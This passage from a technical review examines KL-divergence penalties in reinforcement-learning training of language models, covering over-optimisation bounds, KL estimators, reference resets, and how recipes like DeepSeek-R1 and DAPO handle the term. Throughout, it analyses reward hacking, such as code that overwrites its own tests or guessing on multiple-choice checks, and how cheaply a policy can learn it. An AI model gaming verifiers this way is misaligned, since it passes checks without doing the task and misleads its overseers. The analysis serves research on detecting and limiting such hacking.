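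If the true reward is light-tailed, the square-root bound still applies to it, so a policy this close to the reference is about as good as the reference. Training then produces an enormous proxy reward but no improvement in the true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. If the true reward instead has a heavy negative tail, as it might if a few very rare responses do immense damage, the same construction gives a policy with a negligible KL and an arbitrarily large expected loss.

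Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. On text generated by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings that the larger model scored very highly. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, for a gain of less than 0.03 points. This is good evidence that these reward models don't have the problem in practice, although no search can cover all possible strings.

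Light tails aren't enough to prevent over-optimisation, however. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit. Gao and colleagues instead observed a fall in true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality, but it is noisy for middling responses and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to middling responses whose errors raise their scores, so selecting for high scores doesn't improve quality.

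### Chi-squared divergence

KL is vulnerable to heavy tails because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ² = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − 1

A response that has become a thousand times more likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and as 1,000 in the chi-squared (χ²) average. In the heavy-tailed example, KL falls almost to zero while χ² rises from about 10,000 in the first row to 100,000 in the second and 100 million in the third, so a limit on χ² would exclude these policies.

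Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used χ² to obtain a guarantee about true reward. They assume only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's responses, with standard deviations σ_proxy and σ_true. For any policy with a finite χ²,

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ)·[(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

After both rewards are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the proxy is ρ times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity moves by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder can account for at most √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) of the proxy gain. Any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

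The formula guarantees an improvement only when the right side is positive. Cauchy–Schwarz also limits the rescaled proxy gain to √χ². With a correlation of 0.9, the gain must exceed 44 per cent of that maximum before the formula guarantees any rise in true reward. With a correlation of 0.5, it must exceed 87 per cent. If PPO and GRPO are as inefficient as Monteiro Paes and colleagues found, they may often miss these thresholds.

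Laidlaw and colleagues compared the KL and χ² penalties in a preference-training experiment with a gold reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Both penalties prevented this drop, with KL reaching 16.81 and χ² reaching 16.94 at their best coefficients. The difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, so χ² had at most a slight advantage, though its results varied less from run to run.

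Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, reach a similar conclusion with Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. All these measures are harder to estimate than KL, because a few sampled responses with very large probability ratios can dominate the average, especially when responses are long.

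### Rewards that only accept or reject

A verifier's reward is 0 or 1, so it has no tails, and the heavy-tailed failure can't occur. Any quantity between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = ½, so the square-root bound becomes √(K/2), the same bound Pinsker's inequality gives for the change in any probability. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) applies the inequality to the gap between proxy and true reward and warns that the bound can be loose. From 2 nats upward it is useless, because √(K/2) is at least 1 and no probability can change by more than 1.

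Accept-or-reject rewards do permit an exact calculation of what KL-penalised training aims at. Both Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, start from it. Write r for the verifier's reward and set f = r/β in the identity that began the proof of the square-root bound. The artificial distribution is now

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β) / Z

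where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying the identity by β and rearranging gives

expected reward − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it is smallest when π equals π*. So π* is the optimum.

Every accepted response has the same reward, so the optimum multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, and the probability of each rejected response by 1/Z. Accepted responses as a group become more likely, but their proportions to one another don't change. If one in five accepted responses is a hack under the reference policy, one in five accepted responses is still a hack at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

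Take a prompt on which the reference policy is right 20 per cent of the time and hacks 5 per cent of the time.

| Policy | Correct | Hack | Rejected | Hacks among accepted | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20% | 5% | 75% | 20% | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 20% | 0.47 |
| Optimum, β = 0.25 | 76% | 19% | 5% | 20% | 1.12 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 1.39 |

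Hacking can become more frequent even if the policy inherits the share of hacks among accepted responses from the reference policy. The policy now produces accepted responses to this prompt four times as often, so the rates of hacks and correct answers both quadruple.

The share of hacks among accepted responses stays fixed only within each prompt. Li and colleagues point out that the share pooled over many prompts can rise even at the optimum. Suppose the reference policy passes 90 per cent of the time on an easy prompt, without hacks, and 10 per cent on a hard one, where half the passes are hacks. Hacks then make up 5 per cent of all accepted responses. After training raises both pass rates to 100 per cent, they make up 25 per cent, although neither prompt's share has changed. A rise in the pooled share alone therefore does not show that training has favoured hacks over correct answers.

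### How many nats a pass rate costs

The last row of the table costs 1.39 nats because the limiting policy multiplies each accepted probability by 4, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. In general, moving from a pass rate of p to certainty costs at least log(1/p) nats, which is 4.61 at p = 0.01. Dymetman gives the cost of reaching any pass rate q above p:

KL = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

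Stopping at 90 per cent costs 0.95 nats from p = 0.25 and 3.82 nats from p = 0.01.

These are minimum KL values, reached only if the policy keeps accepted responses in their original proportions. A policy that passes every time has a KL of log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's pass rate, plus its divergence from the reference policy restricted to accepted responses. If a policy starts at a pass rate of 25 per cent and ends at 100 per cent with a KL of 40 nats, 38.6 of those nats come from changes in how often it produces each accepted response. The policy could have switched to hacks, or it could have narrowed its range of correct wordings.

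Dymetman also shows why β is a poor predictor of the resulting pass rate. For the optimal policy to pass 90 per cent of the time, β has to be 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10 per cent of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. A training set mixes easy and hard prompts, so a single β implies different optimal pass rates across them.

### How many nats a hack costs

The formula for pass rates applies to any set of responses, including hacks. It works because sorting responses into two groups and ignoring the differences within each group can't increase KL, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The total KL equals the KL between the two policies' group probabilities plus the average KL within the groups, and that average can't be negative. If the reference policy hacks at rate h and the trained policy at rate q, then K nats must be at least

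q·log(q/h) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − h))

A budget of K nats therefore caps the hack rate. The following figures are illustrative calculations, not experimental results, and assume that the reference policy hacks once in a thousand responses.

| Hack rate after training | Least KL needed (nats) | Rise that Pinsker's inequality allows at that KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 8 points |
| 10% | 0.37 | 43 points |
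| 50% | 2.76 | no limit |
| 90% | 5.89 | no limit |
| near 100% | 6.91 | no limit |

The exact ceiling on the hack rate is much lower than Pinsker's. At 2 nats it is 39 per cent, while Pinsker's inequality gives no limit. But the exact ceiling reaches 100 per cent at about 6.9 nats, which is the total for a whole response, however long. A logged KL is also an average over prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred allows the hack, the model can hack almost every time on those prompts while adding as little as 0.07 nats to the average.

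A similarly small KL divergence is enough to eliminate correct answers. A policy that is right half the time can drop to zero accuracy within 0.69 nats, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time can do so within 1.61. A budget below those amounts guarantees that some correct answers remain, but it would also prevent most learning, because learning to produce a rare correct solution takes as much KL as learning an equally rare hack.

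The ceiling describes the worst case, and the inherited-share result predicts much less hacking. Suppose the reference policy passes a quarter of the time and one response in a thousand is a hack. Hacks are then 0.4 per cent of accepted responses, and they remain at 0.4 per cent when the pass rate reaches 100 per cent. But on a prompt that the model can't solve, hacks are the only accepted responses, and the optimum moves all of its probability towards them. The amount of hacking a given KL allows therefore depends heavily on whether the model could have passed honestly and on whether real training behaves like the optimum.

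### Why training departs from the optimum

In practice, training takes many small gradient steps rather than jumping to the optimum, often with little or no KL penalty. Li and colleagues identify two ways these steps change the proportions of accepted responses.

One of them operates within a single prompt. Suppose each response had its own adjustable score, with probabilities computed from the scores in the usual way. A gradient step on expected reward raises an accepted response's score in proportion to the response's current probability. If y₁ and y₂ are both accepted and V is the prompt's pass rate, then with N prompts in training

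rate of change of log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = (1/N)·(π(y₁) − π(y₂))·(1 − V)

The more common of the two accepted responses gains probability relative to the other, and the drift stops only as the pass rate approaches 1. In the earlier example, a single correct answer with 20 per cent probability would gain relative to a single hack with 5 per cent. The result could reverse if the 20 per cent were split evenly across a hundred wordings of the correct answer, because the hack would then be the most common accepted response. In a real model, the wordings share parameters and their probabilities tend to rise together, so this calculation probably exaggerates the hack's advantage.

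Because prompts share the model's parameters, an update that makes an answer more likely on one prompt usually also changes its probability on others. Li and colleagues, following earlier work on learning dynamics, write the change in a response's log-probability as a sum over the training prompts. Each prompt contributes the covariance between the rewards for its responses and a measure of how strongly updates on those responses affect the response in question.

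For a wrong answer that many prompts could produce, such as code that overwrites its own tests, the sum has a simple interpretation. Prompts where the verifier accepts the answer push it up everywhere. Prompts where the verifier rejects it push it down everywhere, because a rejected response scores below the average. If all prompts have the same pass rate V, and producing the answer on one prompt makes it more likely on the others, the net push has the sign of

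u − V

Here u is the fraction of the model's total probability on that wrong answer that comes from prompts where the verifier accepts it, with each prompt weighted by how strongly it affects the others.

Training pushes a hack with u = 0.3 upwards while the pass rate is 20 per cent, and downwards once the pass rate reaches 60 per cent. A hack that works on every prompt has u = 1, so training never pushes it downwards. A hack that works on only a few prompts may fall below its inherited share, unless the model already produces it mostly on those prompts. To gain on the correct answer, a hack also needs a stronger upward push than the correct answer gets from its own prompt.

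This explains how one training method can suppress some hacks and amplify others, but it doesn't predict hack rates. The formula covers only one part of the interaction between prompts, and Li and colleagues found that the other parts were about as large. In their training runs on a very small multiplication model, the number of prompts that accept the hack no longer mattered when each prompt had its own copy of the model. This suggests that sharing a model across prompts plays a role.

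A KL penalty pulls the share of responses that use a hack back towards its level in the reference policy. It therefore limits hacks that training would amplify, but it also makes it harder for training to remove hacks it would otherwise suppress.

### Why a very small penalty is not enough

In theory, even a tiny β should be enough to preserve the variety inherited from the reference policy. With β at zero, every policy that always passes earns the same reward, whether it keeps that variety or repeats a single accepted response. Any positive β breaks the tie in favour of the policy closest to the reference. Dymetman argues that this fails in practice because a language model usually can't represent that policy exactly. Training then has to select among approximations, and a small β makes that selection depend almost entirely on pass rate.

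One of Dymetman's examples has five possible responses, three of them accepted. One candidate policy passes 93 per cent of the time and almost preserves the original proportions. Another passes 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single response. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. The second candidate's pass rate is 0.05 higher and its KL is 0.78 nats higher, so it scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

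Dymetman then trained a toy model on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, with a verifier that accepted a sequence if its first and last tokens matched. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model chose its last token by looking only at the middle one, so it couldn't follow the rule while keeping the original variety. With β at 0.5, it spread its probability over about 19 sequences. At 0.2 it put 97 per cent on three sequences, and at 0.1 it put the same share on one, "0, 0, 0". The same model could have represented other policies much closer to the ideal one, though with lower pass rates.

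A larger model that could represent the ideal policy also collapsed when β was small, because the early gradient steps pushed it towards a single accepted response before it got near the optimum. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, and a 27-sequence example can't show how strong the effect is in a reasoning model. The collapse matters for hacking because it replaces the policy's inherited share of hacks on that prompt with either zero or 100 per cent, depending on which accepted response survives.

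## How reasoning recipes compute, weaken, reset or drop the KL term

Training runs only estimate the KL divergence, using a handful of responses per prompt. The choice of estimator affects both the KL value that developers log and the direction in which the penalty pushes the policy.

### Estimating KL from sampled tokens

Training software usually estimates KL one token at a time. Once the policy has sampled a token, let r be the reference policy's probability of that token divided by the policy's own. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) sets out three common estimators, which go back to a 2020 note by John Schulman:

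k1 = −log r

k2 = ½(log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The three-response example from the background section can illustrate them if we treat A, B and C as three possible next tokens and use the policy from later in training.

| Token | Reference | Policy | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.92 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
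| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The true KL is 0.68 nats, so k1 and k3 are correct on average and k2 is slightly off. A single k1 value can be negative, even though KL divergence never is. k3 avoids this because log r never exceeds r − 1. The extra r − 1 term in k3 averages to zero over the policy's samples, and in this example it reduces the standard deviation from 0.98 to 0.57. OpenAI used k1 to train InstructGPT, while *DeepSeekMath* used k3, which is how k3 became part of GRPO.

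k3 behaves badly on tokens that the policy has almost abandoned. If a token has a probability of 0.1 under the reference and 0.0001 under the policy, r is 1,000 and k3 is 992, whereas k1 is −6.9. The policy rarely samples such a token, but one occurrence can produce a spike in the logged KL. The problem is worse when the estimator takes the log-probability of a whole response at once, as in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025). If the reference favours a response by 20 nats, k3 is about 485 million and k2 is 200. The paper uses k2 for this reason.

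### Penalising KL in the reward or in the loss

Lambert explains that preference training with PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that the optimiser reduces. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that the two placements are not interchangeable, because an estimator that is right on average can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

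Changing the policy's parameters affects the average KL by changing both which responses the policy samples and the estimate for any given response. A penalty in the reward captures only the change in sampling, while a penalty in the loss captures only the change in the estimate. With k1, the change in the estimate averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always sum to 1. A k1 term in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, but a k1 term in the loss adds noise without pulling the policy towards the reference.

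Shah and colleagues tested the combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics.

| Estimator | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Configurations with the correct gradient also produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain.

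GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues give the gradient of that term, which weights each sampled token by r, the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Averaging over the policy's samples cancels the policy's probabilities and leaves an average over tokens drawn from the reference. At each position, GRPO's penalty therefore follows the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref). It mainly encourages the policy to keep producing the tokens the reference would choose, and does less to deter new behaviour. The logged KL value does not have this bias, so a run can report KL(π ‖ π_ref) correctly while penalising KL(π_ref ‖ π).

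GRPO also omits an importance weight from its KL term. It often makes several updates on each batch of responses, so the later updates use responses from a slightly older policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) points out that each token's k3 value should therefore be multiplied by a weight, w, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the batch was generated. If the probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.20, the token should count twice.

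The weight w matters even at the first update, when it equals 1, because the optimiser also differentiates it. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the token's log-probability is 1 − r without the weight and −w·log r with it. For the nearly abandoned token, these are −999 and −6.9. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adopts the same correction and attributes noisy, unstable updates to the very large gradients that the original formula gives such tokens.

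On two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, Zhang, Liu and colleagues report gains of up to 6 percentage points over a strong recipe without a KL term. Their method also changes the clipping and updates the reference policy during training, so the importance weight may account for only part of the gain.

### Total nats and nats per token

Some software logs the KL summed over a response's tokens, and some logs the mean per token. A long chain of thought can have a large total KL even when its mean per token is small.

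If the reference policy uses a hack in one response in a thousand and the trained policy always uses it, the hack adds about 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, whatever the response length. Over 5,000 tokens, that is only about 0.0014 nats per token. Suppose training has also changed the policy's phrasing slightly throughout, adding 0.01 nats per token. In a 50-token response, the phrasing contributes 0.5 nats and the hack raises the total almost fifteenfold, to 7.4. In a 5,000-token response, the phrasing contributes 50 nats and the hack raises the total to about 57, an increase that ordinary variation between batches could hide.

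The total and the mean can also move in opposite directions. If responses grow from 1,000 tokens at 0.02 nats each to 10,000 tokens at 0.01 nats each, the total rises from 20 to 100 nats while the mean halves. Responses often lengthen during reasoning training, so a rising total may only reflect longer responses.

This makes it very hard to apply a threshold from short replies to long ones. In Ono and colleagues' summarisation experiment, gold reward peaked at around 100 nats with at most 63 tokens. A 5,000-token response would have a budget of about 100 nats, or 0.02 per token, if the total stays the same, and about 7,900 nats if the per-token mean does. The preference-training experiments do not show which is closer. The theoretical limits on hacking don't help, because they no longer rule anything out beyond a few nats. A developer would have to measure the budget again at the reasoning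 model's actual response length.

### From a target KL to a small fixed coefficient

The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019 is the clearest early attempt to hold a policy at a chosen distance. Lambert gives its formula. At each update it computes an error

e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e. Because of that limit, β can change by at most 2 per cent per update, so it needs at least 35 updates to double. Hugging Face's library once included such a controller and later deleted it. According to Lambert, developers who keep a penalty now mostly use a small constant β. A controller that tracked total KL would suit reasoning training poorly anyway, since it would tighten as responses grew longer even if the policy's choice of tokens had not changed much.

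*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, established the practice of using a small, constant KL coefficient. The experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, with rewards from answer checks and unit tests. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with a KL coefficient of 0.001.

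On long responses, a constant coefficient that small discourages diffuse drift far more than hacking, which it hardly restrains. If an accepted answer receives a reward of 1, raising a hack's probability from one in a thousand to certainty adds a penalty of 0.007 and increases the expected reward by almost 1. A general change in wording that adds 0.05 nats per token over 10,000 tokens totals 500 nats, for a penalty of 0.5. Roughly the same trade-off applies in GRPO, which divides both the reward term and the KL term by the response's length, although dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation makes the penalty weaker still.

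*DeepSeek-R1* also explains why the penalty belongs in the loss for long chains of thought. If the penalty is part of the reward, it accumulates with every token. At 0.001 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens accumulates 1 nat and one of 10,000 tokens accumulates 10, so training would favour the shorter one. In the loss, the penalty pulls each token's probabilities towards the reference without rewarding the model for stopping early.

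### How reference resets work

DeepSeek weakened the penalty further by replacing the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. According to its report, a policy can move a long way over thousands of steps, and periodic replacement balances room for exploration against stability. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or 26 intervals of 400 steps.

Each reset makes the reference identical to the policy, so the KL divergence drops to zero and the penalty has no effect at that point. Until the next reset, the penalty slows movement away from the new reference, but it no longer pulls the policy back towards the original model. If the policy has learned a hack by the time of the reset, the new reference includes it, and the penalty will counteract any later update that removes it.

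Adding up the KL readings from each stretch between resets does not give the distance from the original model. In the three-response example, the early policy is 0.17 nats from the original reference. If the reference is reset there, the later policy is 0.19 nats from the new reference. The readings sum to 0.37 nats, but the later policy's actual KL divergence from the original is 0.68 nats.

After many resets, the KL from the original model can be much larger than the KL from the latest reference. KL often grows with the square of the distance when a policy keeps moving in one direction, as Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning without a penalty. If the policy moved equally far in the same direction in each of 26 stretches between resets, its final KL from the original model would be 26², or 676, times the KL measured at the end of any one stretch. A real run changes direction,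 so the true multiple is probably smaller. To measure it, developers have to keep the original model and score responses with it as well.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, like DeepSeek, periodically update the reference policy so that the trained policy can move away from its starting point while the KL term still limits how far it moves between updates.

### Recipes that drop the term

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL term. It trained Qwen2.5-32B to 50 per cent on AIME 2024 in half as many steps as DeepSeek's own run on the same base model, which reached 47 per cent. The paper briefly argues that preference training aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but a model learning long chains of thought can diverge significantly from that point, so the restriction is unnecessary.

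Dropping the KL term soon became common. *GRPO++*, Wolfe's survey of improvements to GRPO, draws on DAPO and on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Wolfe notes that all the work the survey covers omits the KL term. Wolfe's checks on the health of a training run also exclude KL; they are response length, training reward, entropy (how evenly the policy spreads its probability over next tokens) and performance on held-out data.

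*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps the KL term in its objective but varies its strength by domain. It states that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics, but gives no figures for the improvement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains more than ten specialist models with GRPO, using settings "closely aligned" with DeepSeek's earlier work, and does not give their KL coefficient.

DeepSeek-V4 then replaces a final stage of reinforcement learning with training a single model to match the specialists, by minimising its KL divergence from each of them on its own responses. The calculation covers the full vocabulary at every token, so it doesn't need the k1 or k3 estimators. Minimising this divergence pulls the model towards specialists that reinforcement learning has already changed, rather than holding it near its starting point, so it would reproduce a specialist's hacks along with its skills.

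Several other 2026 recipes train without a KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, dropped the reference model because two H100 GPUs could not hold it alongside the policy. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to reason with tools, includes the KL term in its objective but sets the coefficient to zero.

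Some research still keeps the KL term. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) both use a KL coefficient of 0.001, the same value as DeepSeek-R1.

In the table, a dash marks a point that a recipe's description of its training settings leaves open.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reference policy | Stated reason | KL reading |
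|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Adjusted towards a target KL | Starting model | Comparable runs, coherent text | Needed by the controller |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | Room to explore, with stability | Available, but restarts at each reset |
| *DAPO* | None | None | Long reasoning can take the model far from its start | – |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Varies by domain, values not given | – | Mathematics can do better with little or no penalty | Available where the penalty applies |
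| *DeepSeek-V4*, specialists | – | – | – | – |
| GLM-5, as Lambert reports | None | – | Faster improvement | – |
| Kimi K2 to K3, as Lambert reports | None | None | – | No reference to measure from |
| TMax, as Lambert reports | 0 | – | Higher reward | – |
| *Aryabhata 2* | None | None | Memory | No reference to measure from |
| *DeepTool* | 0 | – | – | – |

The last column matters most for a KL budget. For several recipes without the penalty, the papers don't report whether KL is still measured, and it can't be measured during training in recipes without a reference model. How much this hinders detecting hacks is a separate question.

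### Do reasoning models have to move far?

DAPO doesn't directly test its argument for removing the KL term. Its report lists the gain from each technique that helped raise the score from 30 with plain GRPO to 50, but removing the KL term is not among them. Better evidence comes from TMax, where a small penalty lowered the reward, and from DeepSeek-V3.2's mathematics training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached a high score with the penalty in place, but its resets put no limit on how far it could move from the original model, so its result doesn't contradict DAPO.

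How far a reasoning model must move from the reference policy depends on what it has to learn. Making a rare correct solution common takes only a few nats of KL divergence, which a coefficient of 0.001 barely penalises. Learning to write thousands of tokens of self-checking where the starting model wrote a few lines may take hundreds of nats, and then even a coefficient of 0.001 can matter. The argument is therefore most convincing against a large penalty, or against any fixed reference when responses become very long.

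There is also evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay fairly close to the original model without a KL penalty. Lambert cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach those closest in KL to the original. They also found that KL from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much of its earlier abilities a model forgot. These findings are a reason to doubt that a penalty is necessary, but equally a reason to keep measuring KL, since a large value would predict forgetting even if it did not predict reward hacking.

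KL divergence from the reference policy may still be informative even if a large divergence is unavoidable. The budget may just be larger for a reasoning model than for a chat model.

### Does a verifier stay valid far from the start?

The second argument for removing the KL term is that a verifier, unlike a reward model, stays reliable on unfamiliar responses. *DAPO* uses a rule-based reward to avoid reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* uses no neural reward models on reasoning tasks for the same reason, and reports that policies exploited them in large-scale training.

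DeepSeek-R1's training supports the contrast, because it controlled over-optimisation against a reward model by limiting training steps rather than KL divergence. Its second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The stage kept most of the first stage's settings, including the KL penalty coefficient of 0.001.

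A verifier's accuracy doesn't depend on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so it can be wrong even when the policy has barely moved. DeepSeek-R1's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, on which a blind guess passes between 12.5 and 25 per cent of the time. Guessing needs little movement from the starting model. Wolfe notes that developers commonly remove such questions because a policy can earn reward on them without reasoning. DAPO rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, because parsing formulas introduced errors into the reward. These measures make the verifier more reliable, whereas a KL penalty would not have fixed either problem.

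Many reasoning runs also use rewards that don't come from verifiers. DeepSeek-V3.2 mixes reasoning tasks with general ones in a single stage and scores the general ones with a judge model that applies a rubric to each prompt. DeepSeek-V4 trains the policy to act as its own judge on tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scoring highly robust, but a judge that changes with the policy is very different from a fixed answer check. The argument from verifiers doesn't cover tasks scored by a judge, even when the same run trains on mathematics.

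The argument weakens the case for a KL budget in pure RLVR. If a verifier fails on particular prompts rather than at a particular KL divergence from the reference policy, no single KL limit will separate real improvement from hacking. Experiments with exploitable verifiers can test this and show whether KL penalties or reference-policy resets reduce hacking.

### Stability and tool use

The reasons for keeping a KL term mostly concern stability. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty relative to the base model helped when training was asynchronous, meaning that the policy learns from responses generated by much older versions of itself. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a KL term collapsed on tasks that gave a single reward at the end, and its error grew during training. But those models were trained from scratch, so the KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, measured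 distance from the policy that had generated the current batch rather than from a pre-trained reference. The result supports limiting how far each round of updates moves the policy, but it provides little evidence about limiting distance from a starting model.

Developers have moved in the same direction because of large-scale tool use. An agent may take more than twenty turns to finish a task, calling programs and reading their output, and the policy can change before the task ends. The generation software may also assign slightly different probabilities from the training software. Lambert reports that instability in TMax increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five, and concludes that the main problem is now drift from the policy that generated the responses, not drift from the initial model.

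DeepSeek-V3.2 deals with this by discarding some below-average responses. For each one, it averages the log-probability at sampling minus the log-probability under the current policy over all tokens, and leaves the response out of the update if the average exceeds a threshold. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also exclude tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since sampling. These methods use KL or something close to it, but from a reference that changes with every batch.

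### Clipping limits each step

The clipping in PPO and GRPO has the same limitation. It takes the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability when the batch was generated, and stops rewarding further change once that ratio leaves a set range. DAPO sets the range at 0.8 to 1.28. The higher upper limit gives rare tokens more room to become common, which helps exploration but can also make unwanted responses more likely.

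Within those limits, a token's probability can rise by 28 per cent per batch. A hack that depends on one token with a probability of one in a thousand could therefore approach certainty in about 28 batches. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the clip parameter was 10, which allows an elevenfold increase per batch, so three batches would be enough. Actual learning is slower because the learning rate is small, so the calculation shows only that clipping would not stop the hack.

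In the formula *DeepTool* gives for a single update per batch, neither clipping nor the KL term limits how far the policy moves from its reference. The KL coefficient is zero, and the ratio being clipped compares the policy with itself, so it always equals 1 and the clip never takes effect. The paper nevertheless describes clipping as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy.

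### Penalties based on other divergences

Some researchers keep a penalty but change what it measures. The standard KL divergence, often called reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's responses. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses instead. It becomes very large when the trained policy stops producing something that the reference often produced, so penalising it should preserve variety.

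In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied a side effect of RLVR. Models become more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but sometimes less likely to solve it in many attempts, because their solutions become too similar. The paper reports the decline over many attempts both with reverse KL and with no KL term. These models solved only about 85 per cent of the problems they could solve before training.

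The DPH-RL method first samples responses from the starting model and uses them to sort the prompts. On prompts the model already solves almost every time, training applies forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative, to preserve what the model can do. On harder prompts, it applies the reward with no penalty. This improved both first-attempt and many-attempt results on mathematics and database queries. The reference model doesn't have to run during training because its responses come from a fixed dataset.

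In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose RAPO, which combines forward KL with a reference policy that becomes flatter where rewards are low. They argue that reverse KL traps the policy among responses that the reference can already produce, since the optimal policy gives zero probability to anything the reference gives zero. But language models seldom give a response exactly zero probability. At a coefficient of 0.001, raising a solution's probability from one in a million to one adds a KL penalty of only 0.014. The harder problem is that training with a few samples per prompt will almost never find that solution.

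RAPO's results with 1,024 attempts per problem were mixed. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RAPO solved 71 per cent of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 66 per cent when trained with GRPO and reverse KL. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with RAPO solved 63 per cent of AIME 2024 problems, slightly fewer than the GRPO-trained model or the untrained model.

Forward KL would be a poor substitute for reverse KL as a warning of new behaviour. If a policy goes from hacking in one response in a thousand to hacking in half of them, reverse KL is at least 2.76 nats. Forward KL can be as low as 0.69 nats, because the reference policy's usual responses have only halved in probability. Forward KL is much more sensitive to the loss of old behaviour than to the appearance of new behaviour.

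## Experiments in which the verifier can be exploited

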